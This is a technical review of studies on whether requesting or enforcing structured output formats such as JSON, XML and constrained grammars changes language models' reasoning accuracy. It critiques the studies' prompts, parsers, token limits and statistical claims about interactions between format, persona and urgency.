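Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured generation. He mainly objected that the prompts were not equivalent. The free-text prompt spelled out the form of the response, but the JSON-mode prompt for Llama-3-8B on Last Letter told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or field or mentioning JSON. Llama scored below 10% with that prompt and about 70% with free text.

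Kurt also rescored one set of Llama's free-text responses with three parsers. A strict pattern found the right answer in 35% of them. Tam and colleagues' parser, a second language model, found it in 57%, and a longer list of patterns found it in 61%. The choice of parser could change the free-text score by 26 points.

Kurt then wrote a new JSON prompt with the schema and a worked example. Llama scored higher when software enforced JSON than when the prompt only requested it: 77% versus 73% on Last Letter, 78% versus 77% on GSM8K, and 44% versus 41% on Shuffled Objects. Kurt took this as proof that structure improves performance, but Last Letter has 150 test questions, so its 4-point gain is six answers. His schema also required exactly four capital letters, which rules out some wrong answers.

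Kurt's comparison between JSON and prose has the same weakness he had criticised. Llama scored about 65% with a free-text prompt, but the JSON prompt also assigned an expert persona and described the task in different words. He did show that a better prompt could avoid the collapse on Last Letter, and that enforcing a structured answer did no visible harm to one small model's performance.

Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's newer schema enforcement. On GSM8K the model scored 94.6% in free text, 87.2% when the prompt requested a format and 91.7% with an enforced schema. On Last Letter it did best with the enforced schema, scoring 86.1% compared with 83.1% in free text. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, now recommends schema enforcement over JSON mode, and its math example lists the steps before the final answer.

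### Why the working must come first

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for putting the steps before the answer. It considers formats that allow only a finite set of answers, such as "yes" or "no". A transformer, the type of network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of consecutive operations per token. If the format also caps the number of tokens, the limit on total consecutive operations stays the same however long the question is.

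Theorists had already shown that circuits of constant depth, which define a complexity class called $TC^0$, can reproduce such a computation. Deciding whether a network of one-way roads has a route from one town to another is probably outside this class. A model restricted to "yes" or "no" therefore can't solve this problem for networks of every size, unless two complexity classes that most theorists consider different are equal.

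Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit because each new token adds another round of computation. A suitably built transformer can simulate any step-by-step procedure if it can write enough tokens. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the answer grammar $G$ to $G_a \to RG$, which puts a reasoning part $R$ before the answer. They prove that this restores the lost computational power while the answer still follows $G$.

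The proof concerns what is possible as questions grow without bound, so it gives no estimate of how many points a model will lose on GSM8K. It also doesn't apply to a JSON object with an open-ended reasoning field. The limit comes from the lack of intermediate steps, so it would also affect a free-form prompt that demands a single letter.

Their experiments are consistent with this reading. In GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with variables in place of numbers, the model must answer with a formula. Their method, CRANE, lets the model reason freely and enforces the grammar only between the markers "<<" and ">>". The table shows accuracy for four of the nine models.

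| Model | Free, answer only | Enforced, answer only | Free, with steps | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 12% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

Enforcing the grammar on a bare answer changed accuracy by −1 to +5 points across the nine models, so blocking tokens did almost no harm. CRANE was the most accurate method for all nine, beating free reasoning by 2 to 10 points. Part of its advantage came from producing fewer invalid formulas. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 82% of formulas were valid after free reasoning and 94% with CRANE.

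### Enforcement with the prompt held fixed

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement can't hurt if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Let $R$ be the reasoning that the model has already written and $Y^*$ the correct answer, which the format must allow. Then

$$P_C(Y^* \mid R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid R)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^* \mid R),$$

because every $Z_t$ is at most 1. In the example above, the probability of "A" rose from 30% to 75% in exactly this way.

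The result depends on strict scoring, which marks "The answer is A" wrong if the format requires a bare "A", although a lenient parser would accept both. It also assumes fixed reasoning, so it doesn't cover enforcement that begins while the model is still reasoning inside a JSON field.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, where the JSON object had a "reason" field followed by an "answer" field, enforcing the format raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 42.1% to 71.8% and Gemma2-9B's from 0% to 86.7%. These gains come almost entirely from making the responses readable to the parser. The parser rejected otherwise valid JSON if the model put it in a code block, as chat models often do, which probably explains Gemma's zero. Without enforcement, the parser could read 58.7% of Llama's responses, and accuracy among those was 71.7% (42.1 / 0.587),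 almost exactly the score with enforcement.

They also separated rules about layout from rules about which answers are possible. In one Last Letter setup, the model reasoned in prose and then answered in JSON. Enforcing the JSON layout left Llama's score at 53.6%, but also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one case, the model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but joined them as "aaday", which the four-letter rule changed to "aady". That correction is useful in an application, but the rule gives the model information about the answer, so the gain isn't purely an effect of format.

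Reasoning inside JSON still lowered accuracy for some models. With the output format enforced in both cases, Llama scored 71.8% on GSM8K when it reasoned inside the JSON object and 77.8% when it reasoned in prose first. Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.4% and 75.8%, while Gemma2-9B scored 86.7% both ways. On Last Letter, Llama fell to 2.0% with reasoning inside JSON, even though the prompt named both fields. Kurt had obtained 77% on that task with a Llama 3 model of the same size, also with enforced JSON. His prompt included a worked example, which he considered its most important part, while the prompt from Nguyen and colleagues did not. A small model may therefore need more than a description of the schema.

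### The Format Tax

Lee and colleagues measured both losses on a larger scale. They tested six open and four closed models on GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and their multiple-choice version of ZebraLogic, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The prompts described the format with a grammar, solved examples or both, and they ran each prompt with and without enforcing the format. Every format had a place for reasoning before the answer, and reasoning mode was off.

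Correct answers received credit even if the response broke the format. This matters most on MATH-500, where the structured format lowered scores by an average of 10.1 points with rule-based scoring but 6.6 points with a language model as the judge. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from correct answers that the rules missed.

The table shows average accuracy over the three benchmarks and the average change, in percentage points, over the four formats.

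| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
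| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the open models, Lee and colleagues compared free-form and structured answers question by question. Across six models, three benchmarks, four formats and two enforcement settings, 72 of the 144 comparisons showed a significant loss and 4 a significant gain. If formats had no effect, about 7 comparisons would be significant by chance, split between losses and gains. Chance could therefore explain the 4 gains, but it would produce far fewer than 72 losses.

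The losses were most common on MATH-500 (40 of 48 comparisons) and ZebraLogic (26 of 48). Only 7 of the 48 comparisons on GPQA Diamond were significant in either direction, but science questions may still be affected. Qwen3-32B lost about as much on GPQA Diamond as on the other two benchmarks, but with 198 questions a loss of several points is hard to distinguish from noise.

To separate the effect of requesting a format from that of enforcing it, Lee and colleagues used the prompt with both a grammar and examples, and varied only the enforcement. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, benchmark and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone. Across all prompts, enforcement raised the share of valid responses from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

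Overall, asking for a format lowers scores more than enforcing it does. But enforcement has a larger effect than these averages suggest in one very common case, JSON on MATH-500. Asking for JSON there lowered the six open models' scores by 6.6 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 4.3. SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points from the request and a further 10.9 from enforcement.

Shorter reasoning may explain part of the loss. In about 110,000 pairs of responses to the same question, the structured one was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens. About a quarter of the correct free-form answers became wrong in a structured format, and the rate exceeded 40% where the format had shortened or lengthened the response most. This is a correlation, and hard questions could cause both large changes in length and unstable answers. Some of those answers would also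 have changed if the model had simply answered again.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that small models should lose the most performance, because following a schema takes up a larger share of their capacity. Lee and colleagues' results support this only weakly. Within the Qwen and OLMo families the smaller model did lose more, but Qwen3-32B lost more on average than SmolLM3-3B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters.

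### Newer closed models

The average scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did not fall when the prompt only asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano gained 7 to 14 points on ZebraLogic, depending on the format, but lost about 1.5 points on each of the other two benchmarks. Haiku's scores barely changed or rose slightly on all three benchmarks. All three models are small or fast versions of their developers' models, so their results are only indirect evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

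Enforcement sharply lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in every format except JSON. On MATH-500, asking for XML lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 59.4 points, from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model stopped doing the calculations and wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field. Its responses shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and enforcement. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI trained the newer model on enforced JSON and that this training didn't generalize to other grammars.

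### Answering first and formatting second

If the format lowers scores because the model must reason and format at the same time, separating the two should help. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with the six open models. One was to let the model answer freely and then ask it to convert the answer. The other was to switch on reasoning mode. The table shows the average change over the three benchmarks, in whole points, compared with free-form answers in the same reasoning setting.

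| Model | One step | Two steps | One step, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −7 | +1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −8 | +2 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −1 | +4 | 0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −5 | +2 | 0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −4 | +2 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −4 | 0 | +4 |

Two-step formatting significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format and made 2 worse (3%), with an average gain of 6.8 points. Reasoning mode improved 43 and made 11 worse (15%), 8 of them on ZebraLogic. Its average gain was 9.2 points, but that seems to include the ordinary benefit of more reasoning as well as the recovery of performance lost to the format.

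Both methods let the model finish its reasoning before it has to format the answer. In the two-step version, the first prompt doesn't mention a format. In reasoning mode, the prompt requests a format from the start, but the request hardly affects the trace. Questions that got long traces without a format request also tended to get long traces with one (an average correlation of 0.72), and at most 3% of the sentences in the traces mentioned the format.

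One weakness of the reasoning-mode results is that the 8,192-token limit probably cut off many of the traces. With reasoning mode on, OLMo 3.1 32B's free-form accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 53.7% to 42.9%, and OLMo 3 7B's from 43.3% to 31.8%. For these models, the format seems harmless to accuracy partly because the free-form baseline was unusually low. The limit could also explain some of the cases that reasoning mode made worse.

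Having the model answer in prose and then format the answer in a second call can also lower accuracy. When the second prompt gave Qwen3-8B a LaTeX grammar without an example, the model scored 36 points below its free-form accuracy on ZebraLogic. A second call also roughly doubles the number of tokens. CRANE avoids the second call by switching between free and constrained generation within one response. A method from Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) also uses a single response, letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token and enforcing the format from there. In the later tests on GSM8K and Last Letter, that method added fewer than 15 tokens per response.

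### A study that blames enforcement

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about where the loss of accuracy arises. He tested three models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs per condition and reasoning mode off.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form | 83.9% | 90.9% | 73.8% |
| Accuracy, JSON requested | 80.5% | 95.1% | 79.5% |
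| Accuracy, JSON enforced | 55.2% | 93.9% | 75.1% |
| Cost of request, in points | 3.4 | −4.2 | −5.7 |
| Cost of enforcement, in points | 25.3 | 1.2 | 4.4 |

Requesting JSON raised accuracy for two models and lowered it by 3.4 points for the third. Enforcing the format lowered Llama's accuracy by 25.3 points, or about 50 of the 200 problems, which is too large a loss to be due to chance. Verma had already caught one false format effect, which came from his first run. He had left reasoning mode on for Qwen3-8B's free-form answers, and truncation reduced its accuracy to 27.2%.

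Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and their different benchmarks may explain why its results differ. Lee and colleagues found that asking for JSON lowered its MATH-500 score by 9.1 points and that enforcing JSON lowered it by another 6.5. GSM8K is much easier for this model, so writing out slightly less reasoning may not reduce its accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also found that it scored about the same on GSM8K whether it reasoned inside enforced JSON (90.9%) or in prose first (91.4%).

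The Llama result is harder to explain, since Lee and colleagues tested no Llama model. The most important missing detail is the schema, which Verma does not give. If it had no reasoning field or let the answer come first, Llama may have written its steps outside the JSON when the prompt only requested the format, and been unable to write them when the format was enforced. Munkhbat and colleagues found that a smaller Llama model lost more than half its accuracy on GSM8K when a prompt shortened its working. But Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2 points under the same schema, so it must have either written its steps within the JSON or needed few of them.

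A general weakness of Llama models under enforcement seems less likely. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama3-8B scored 71.8% with enforced JSON and a reasoning field, and its readable answers were just as accurate without enforcement. Truncated responses or a software fault remain possible explanations. Reading the enforced responses would probably reveal the cause, because missing steps, cut-off text and ordinary arithmetic errors are easy to tell apart.

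The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Enforcement can lower scores by 1.6 points on average and still cause a very large drop for one model, as it does for GPT-5.4 nano in Lee and colleagues' own data. Three models on one easy benchmark are too few to show that enforcement is usually the main cause of lost points, but they do show that an average from other models can't guarantee that enforcement is safe for a particular one.

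### Tasks where structure helps

A format can raise accuracy when it rules out wrong answers. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode matched or beat free text on several classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the clearest gain, on a task that required choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. They suggest that restricting the output prevented errors in selecting an option.

Structure also helps when the answer must be written in a formal language. FOLIO contains 203 reasoning problems, which the model must translate into logical formulas for a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned freely, only 57% of its translations were valid input for the prover, and 32.0% led to the correct result. With an enforced grammar that allowed reasoning in comments, 86% were valid and 39.4% led to the correct result. CRANE raised the share of correct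 results to 46.3% without producing more valid translations than the grammar alone.

On ZebraLogic, requiring a reasoning field sometimes kept models from answering before they had worked through the puzzle. OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without reasoning in 16% of its free-form responses, and the structured formats prevented this. When Lee and colleagues excluded those responses, most of the model's gains disappeared. Nemotron 3 Nano often began its free-form answers by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues, whereas JSON made it reason in order. For GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the researchers read 100 puzzles per model that were solved only in the structured format. Most of the free-form failures were reasoning errors, so better answer extraction would not have removed the gain.

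An answer with a valid structure can still have incorrect content, so *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores the two separately. In Verma's test of function calls, in which a model must pick a software function and fill in its inputs, enforcing the structure raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

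## Experiments that vary difficulty, schema length and several prompt features at once

A schema that doesn't lower accuracy on easy questions might lower it on hard ones, and a persona that has no effect alone might have one when the prompt also requires JSON. Experiments that change one feature on one benchmark can't reveal either pattern. A few recent studies vary difficulty, schema length or several features together, and their most striking results often have simpler explanations than the ones proposed.

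### The same schema on easy and hard math

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 100 GSM8K problems and 100 problems from MATH-Hard, the hardest level of a competition benchmark. The 82-character control prompt told the model to think step by step and then give a number. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long, and its schema had fields for a restatement of the problem, its type and difficulty, every known value with its unit, likely pitfalls, and a sanity check for each step.

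That prompt requires more content as well as a different format, so Fan added a third prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose under labelled headings. The gap between the short and prose prompts estimates the effect of the extra content, and the gap between the prose and JSON prompts estimates the effect of the format.

On GSM8K, JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points for any model. The results on MATH-Hard, averaged over three runs, were very different.

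| Model | Short prompt | Same content in prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan concludes that a format does not hurt performance when a model has capacity to spare, but that near the model's limits, keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and fields competes with the reasoning. Haiku's 36-point loss, which seems to be the best evidence for this explanation, came mostly from the token limit.

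### Truncation that looks like a reasoning failure

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of Haiku's 100 JSON responses were cut off, and 45 of those were wrong. If about 52 responses were right overall, Haiku got roughly 48 of its 51 complete responses right. Fan raised the limit and ran the JSON prompt again.

| Prompt and token limit | Truncated responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
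| JSON, 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| JSON, 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| JSON, 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

At the highest limit, the loss was 4.7 points. Fan doesn't report a score for the prose prompt at that limit, so prose and JSON can't be compared fairly there. The JSON score of 84.0% is higher than the 80.7% for prose at the lower limit. There is therefore no good evidence that JSON is worse for Haiku than the same content in prose. Lee and colleagues also found no average loss for this model when they requested a format.

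Fan reports no parsing failures, but this doesn't rule out a scoring problem, because when the scorer couldn't read a response as JSON, it took the last number in the text. A response that stopped halfway through a calculation therefore still had an "answer", usually an intermediate result. Fan also examined 35 problems that Haiku solved with the short prompt and missed with JSON. Fan classified 20 of them as omitted reasoning and suggests that Haiku cut its derivation short to fill in the remaining fields. But if these responses came from the 2,048-token run, nearly all of them were truncated.

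A fixed token limit on responses can produce a false link between difficulty and format, because hard questions and long schemas both lengthen the response. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found the same kind of error in a logic test. They gave GPT-4o chains of five operations with "XOR", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and with "ZENT", an invented name for the same operation. Under a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 98% with XOR and 44% with ZENT. When the limit was 2,048 tokens, its ZENT score was 100%. GPT-4o wrote an average of 187 tokens for XOR and 357 for ZENT, so the 256-token limit fell between the two averages.

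Such limits are not rare. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found that its own limits had truncated 65% of responses on MMLU, and it recommends keeping truncation below 5%.

GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy even though none of its JSON responses reached the token limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 tokens changed its accuracy only from 34% to 36%. Extra content explains only part of the drop, because accuracy also fell by about 19 points between the prose prompt and the JSON prompt. The JSON responses were longer than the free-form ones (852 tokens against 752), but they also had to include restatements, units and checks, so they may have contained less working on the problem itself.

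### Four schema lengths

Fan then kept the MATH-Hard problems and varied the schema. The answer-only schema (73 characters) had one field for a number. The light schema (117 characters) put one reasoning field before the answer, and the medium schema (177 characters) had fields for an approach and a list of steps. The heavy schema was the 1,774-character one from the main test.

| Model | Short prompt | Answer only | Light | Medium | Heavy |
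|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

The light schema lowered no model's accuracy by more than a point. As the schema grew larger, the two OpenAI models became less accurate. Haiku lost accuracy only with the heavy schema, probably because of truncation.

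The heavy schema is ten times as long as the medium one and also has more fields and deeper nesting, so the experiment can't show which of these differences reduces performance. *Prove What You Can* (2026) provides some evidence that a schema with many parts need not reduce performance. Its schema for logic problems has separate parts for goals, derivations and verdicts, each beginning with a free-text reasoning field. The method's accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on one benchmark and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. This evidence is only indirect, because the two methods differ in more than format.

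### Why answer-only formats suppress reasoning

GPT-4o fell to 17% with the answer-only schema mainly because the prompt asked for only a number in one field, and a model that follows this instruction writes no steps before its answer. The JSON format had little to do with the drop. The other three models probably wrote out their working anyway and put the JSON at the end, which the scorer would have accepted.

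Rao and colleagues found the same effect without JSON. They gave GPT-4o two-step problems with another invented operator, which is true only when both inputs are false. When told to answer only "True" or "False", the model used about 8 tokens and got 33% right. When asked for the steps, it used about 500 tokens and got all 30 problems right.

Forced function calls can have a similar effect. If the developer makes the call compulsory, the response can consist of the function's inputs alone, with no prose before them. Fan compared several ways of getting a structured answer from GPT-4o-mini on MATH-Hard:

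| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Free-form answer | 60% |
| Reasoning in one turn, function call in the next | 59% |
| Optional function call | 57% |
| Provider's JSON mode, no schema | 51% |
| Heavy JSON schema in the prompt | 34% |
| Forced function call | 10% |

When the function call was optional, GPT-4o-mini used it on only 8 of 100 problems, so its score mostly reflects free-form answers. GPT-4o often wrote its reasoning and called the function in the same response. It scored 57%, about the same as its free-form score of 56%.

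The forced calls still had a median length of 328 tokens, far more than one number needs, so the model was writing something besides the answer. Lack of space for prose may therefore not fully explain a score as low as 10%. The ranking still agrees with the experiments on two-step formatting, because scores barely fell with the methods that let the model finish reasoning first.

### Does spare capacity decide the cost?

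Fan tested the capacity explanation with a regression over four models and four hard benchmarks. Fan estimated a model's capacity for each benchmark from its accuracy on the other benchmarks, so that the scores being explained were not also used to measure capacity. Models with higher capacity lost less accuracy when answering in JSON (p = 0.004).

However, the two high-capacity models are recent Anthropic models and the two low-capacity models are older OpenAI models, so the regression can't separate the effect of capacity from the effects of the developer's training methods or the model's age.

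Haiku and Sonnet are hard to reconcile with the theory, because they had almost the same accuracy on MATH-Hard with the short prompt but very different losses with JSON. Fan argues that Haiku works less efficiently and so has less surplus capacity. On the 77 problems that both models solved with the short prompt, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. But a model that writes seven times as much will reach a token limit sooner, which explains the difference in losses without any competition between formatting and reasoning. Sonnet's apparent immunity is also uncertain, because Fan's later reruns of the heavy schema gave scores about 30 points lower.

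On other benchmarks, the drop in GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with JSON doesn't closely follow its baseline accuracy either. On a task that involves tracking swapped objects, its accuracy was 90% with free-form answers and fell 24 points with JSON. On GSM8K, it fell 4 points from 95%.

Fan also checked for a loss of accuracy in a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. The table counts the questions the model got right under only one of the two prompts.

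| Benchmark | Questions | Right only with short prompt | Right only with JSON | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 2020–2024 | 133 | 10 | 3 | 0.092 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 17 | 9 | 0.169 |
| HLE, math | 500 | 41 | 40 | 1.0 |

On AIME, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0%. Thirteen questions were answered correctly under only one of the two prompts, and they split 10 to 3. If the format made no difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to favor either prompt, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. The loss is not significant on AIME or GPQA Diamond alone. Combining the two gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose that combination after seeing the results, and adding HLE raises p to 0.17.

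Fan excludes HLE, arguing that the model does too badly on it for format to matter. Yet Opus answered 28.8% of those questions correctly, so it had 144 correct answers to lose. Fan's theory now predicts small losses at high accuracy, large ones at intermediate accuracy and none at low accuracy. Unless someone sets the boundaries between these ranges in advance, almost any result will fit the theory. It is plausible that the format modestly lowers Opus's accuracy, but these data don't establish that it does.

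A long schema can greatly reduce some models' accuracy on hard problems, even without truncation. One of several possible reasons is that hard problems leave less spare capacity for handling the schema.

### Main effects and interactions

Two prompt features interact if the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose a model gets these scores under four prompts (the numbers are invented).

| | Free-form answer | JSON | Effect of JSON |
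|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 80% | 78% | −2 |
| Expert persona | 81% | 70% | −11 |
| Effect of persona | +1 | −8 | |

The main effect of JSON is its average effect over both rows, −6.5 points. The main effect of the persona is −3.5. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of JSON, −11 − (−2) = −9 points. It also equals the combined prompt's actual score minus the score predicted by adding the separate effects. JSON alone lowers the score by 2 points and the persona alone raises it by 1, so the predicted score is 79%, but the model scores 70%.

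Someone who tested each feature alone would have concluded that both were harmless. The main effects are also misleading, since the average loss of 6.5 points from JSON doesn't match the loss in either row.

Interactions can also be small. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), a study of agents that repair code for specialised chips, uses the same definitions to compare two repair methods on two models. The better method led by 22.2 points with one model and 18.5 with the other, an interaction of −3.7 points, so the choice of model hardly affects which method to use.

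### "No causal impact" in 43 of 48 scenarios

*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on eight tasks with every combination of five personas and four output formats. The personas were a role suited to the task (a math teacher for GSM8K, for example), a chef, a detective, a judge and an artist. The formats were plain text, JSON, XML and YAML. In every format, GPT-4o had to give its reasoning before its answer, which makes the prompts unusually comparable.

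For each task and format, Yuan and colleagues tested whether the format changed accuracy, combining the evidence from all five personas, and they ran a similar test for the personas. They then assigned each case a causal diagram, such as "independence" when neither test was significant. Their main result is that the format had no causal impact in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Eight tasks and three formats make only 24 distinct cases, but Yuan and colleagues counted each one twice, once at a significance level of 0.05 and once at 0.10. The format had a significant effect in 2 of the 24 cases at the 0.05 level and 3 at the 0.10 level. Chance alone would produce about 1.2 and 2.4. One of the significant effects was a gain, from 94.0% to 97.7%, with YAML on a task of joining the last letters of words.

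So there is little sign that these short schemas affected GPT-4o, which agrees with Fan's result for the light schema. The tests don't support the stronger claim of "no causal impact", because data that yield a non-significant result are compatible with no effect but may be just as compatible with a large one. On a 40-question task about managing computer networks, for example, GPT-4o scored 25% in plain text and 33% in JSON (p = 0.179), and Yuan and colleagues classified this result as independence. To show that an effect is absent or negligible, they would have needed an equivalence test like Ku's.

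Scores near the top of the scale add to the problem. In plain text, GPT-4o scored 95.4% on GSM8K and 99.2% on tracking swapped objects, so a helpful format could barely raise either score. OpenAI's o3 scored 100% on the swapping task in all three structured formats. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning models are more resilient, but a task that was too easy for o3 would produce the same result.

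Their appendices report larger effects. GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, fell from 98.5% to 85.9% on the swapping task with JSON. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84% to 60% on GSM8K, even counting only questions with readable responses. But function calls don't necessarily suppress reasoning. GPT-4o scored 96.0% on GSM8K when it answered through a function call with a reasoning field before the answer, compared with 95.4% in plain text.

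Combining the personas can also hide an interaction. Yuan and colleagues ran one task three times, with 1,782 yes-or-no questions on whether a statement about a bank customer was accurate. Their published averages imply that, in the second run, XML scored 5.0 points higher than JSON with the suitable role but 2.4 points lower with the other four. In the third run, XML scored 3.4 points higher with the suitable role and 2.2 points lower with the others. A difference of 6 to 7 points over so many questions is hard to attribute to chance, but all the formats on this task count as "independence". They tested for a link between persona and format only where both had significant effects, so they give no estimate of the interaction for most cases.

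### Format, persona and urgency in code generation

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) measured interactions directly by combining three formats (free-form, JSON, XML), three personas (none, a developer, a senior Python expert) and three levels of urgency (none, a request for care, a production emergency with jobs at stake). Five OpenAI models wrote solutions to 164 Python problems under all 27 combinations, and a program ran hidden tests on each solution.

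The interaction is the actual score minus the sum of the bare prompt's score and the three separate effects:

$$I = Y_{\text{all three}} - (Y_{\text{bare}} + \Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{persona}} + \Delta_{\text{urgency}})$$

The largest one was −12.2 points, for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. Converted from percentages to problems solved, the calculation looks like this:

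| Prompt | Problems solved | Change from bare prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 121 | |
| JSON only | 130 | +9 |
| Expert persona only | 117 | −4 |
| Moderate urgency only | 135 | +14 |
| Predicted for all three | 140 | +19 |
| Actual for all three | 120 | −1 |

Jadhav and colleagues describe this as a 12.2-point degradation, but the combined prompt solved only one problem fewer than the bare prompt. The 20 missing problems are gains that JSON and urgency produced separately but not when combined. The other combinations show the same pattern. Across GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, only 2 of the 16 triple combinations scored below the bare prompt, each by one problem.

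Gains might fail to add up because both features fix the same fault. If the bare prompt sometimes led to long explanations that reached the 512-token limit or confused the program that extracts the code, either a format rule or an urgent tone could fix this, leaving nothing for the other to fix. The o3-mini results suggest that something was wrong with the bare prompt, because the model scored 59.8% with it and at least 77% under every other condition. Those conditions included ones that added only a persona or urgency, and a persona is unlikely to improve programming by 17 points.

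This formula doubles any error in the baseline. Each separate effect is a difference from the bare prompt, so if the bare score is 3 points too low, every interaction comes out 6 points too negative.

The statistical evidence is also weak. Jadhav and colleagues compared pairs of prompts but didn't test for interactions between features. Their clearest result for GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.004) compares the best single feature with the worst combination of three, which exaggerates the difference. Comparing the same combination with JSON alone gives p = 0.076.

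They suggest XML as the safer choice when a prompt has several constraints. That fits the results for GPT-4o-mini, whose interactions averaged −10.7 points with JSON and −4.6 with XML, but not those for GPT-4o, whose interactions averaged about −1 with JSON and −7 with XML. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had average interactions between +1 and +2 points, so these newer models from the same developer showed no general problem with combined features. Persona had almost no main effect in any of the four models, as in most of the persona experiments.

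### Interactions with a clear cause

Some interactions are large enough to see without careful statistics. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) gave models tasks that required a tool call, such as a web search. Six open models made tool calls in every session when they could answer freely, but in none when the software also enforced a JSON schema. Each condition had only five runs, but the result was the same for every open model and didn't change when a setting required tool calls.

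Li and colleagues traced the cause to the software's constrained decoding. Qwen models begin a tool call with "<", which was blocked because a JSON object can't begin with it. When the models used their tools first and the software enforced the schema only in a second pass, the tool-call rate returned to 100%. GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model, called its tools under both conditions.

The effect of format can also depend on input length. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that models recalled facts almost perfectly in every layout up to about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, layout began to affect accuracy, and one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between the best and worst layouts at 128,000 tokens. This was a test of recall, and most reasoning benchmarks have far shorter prompts.

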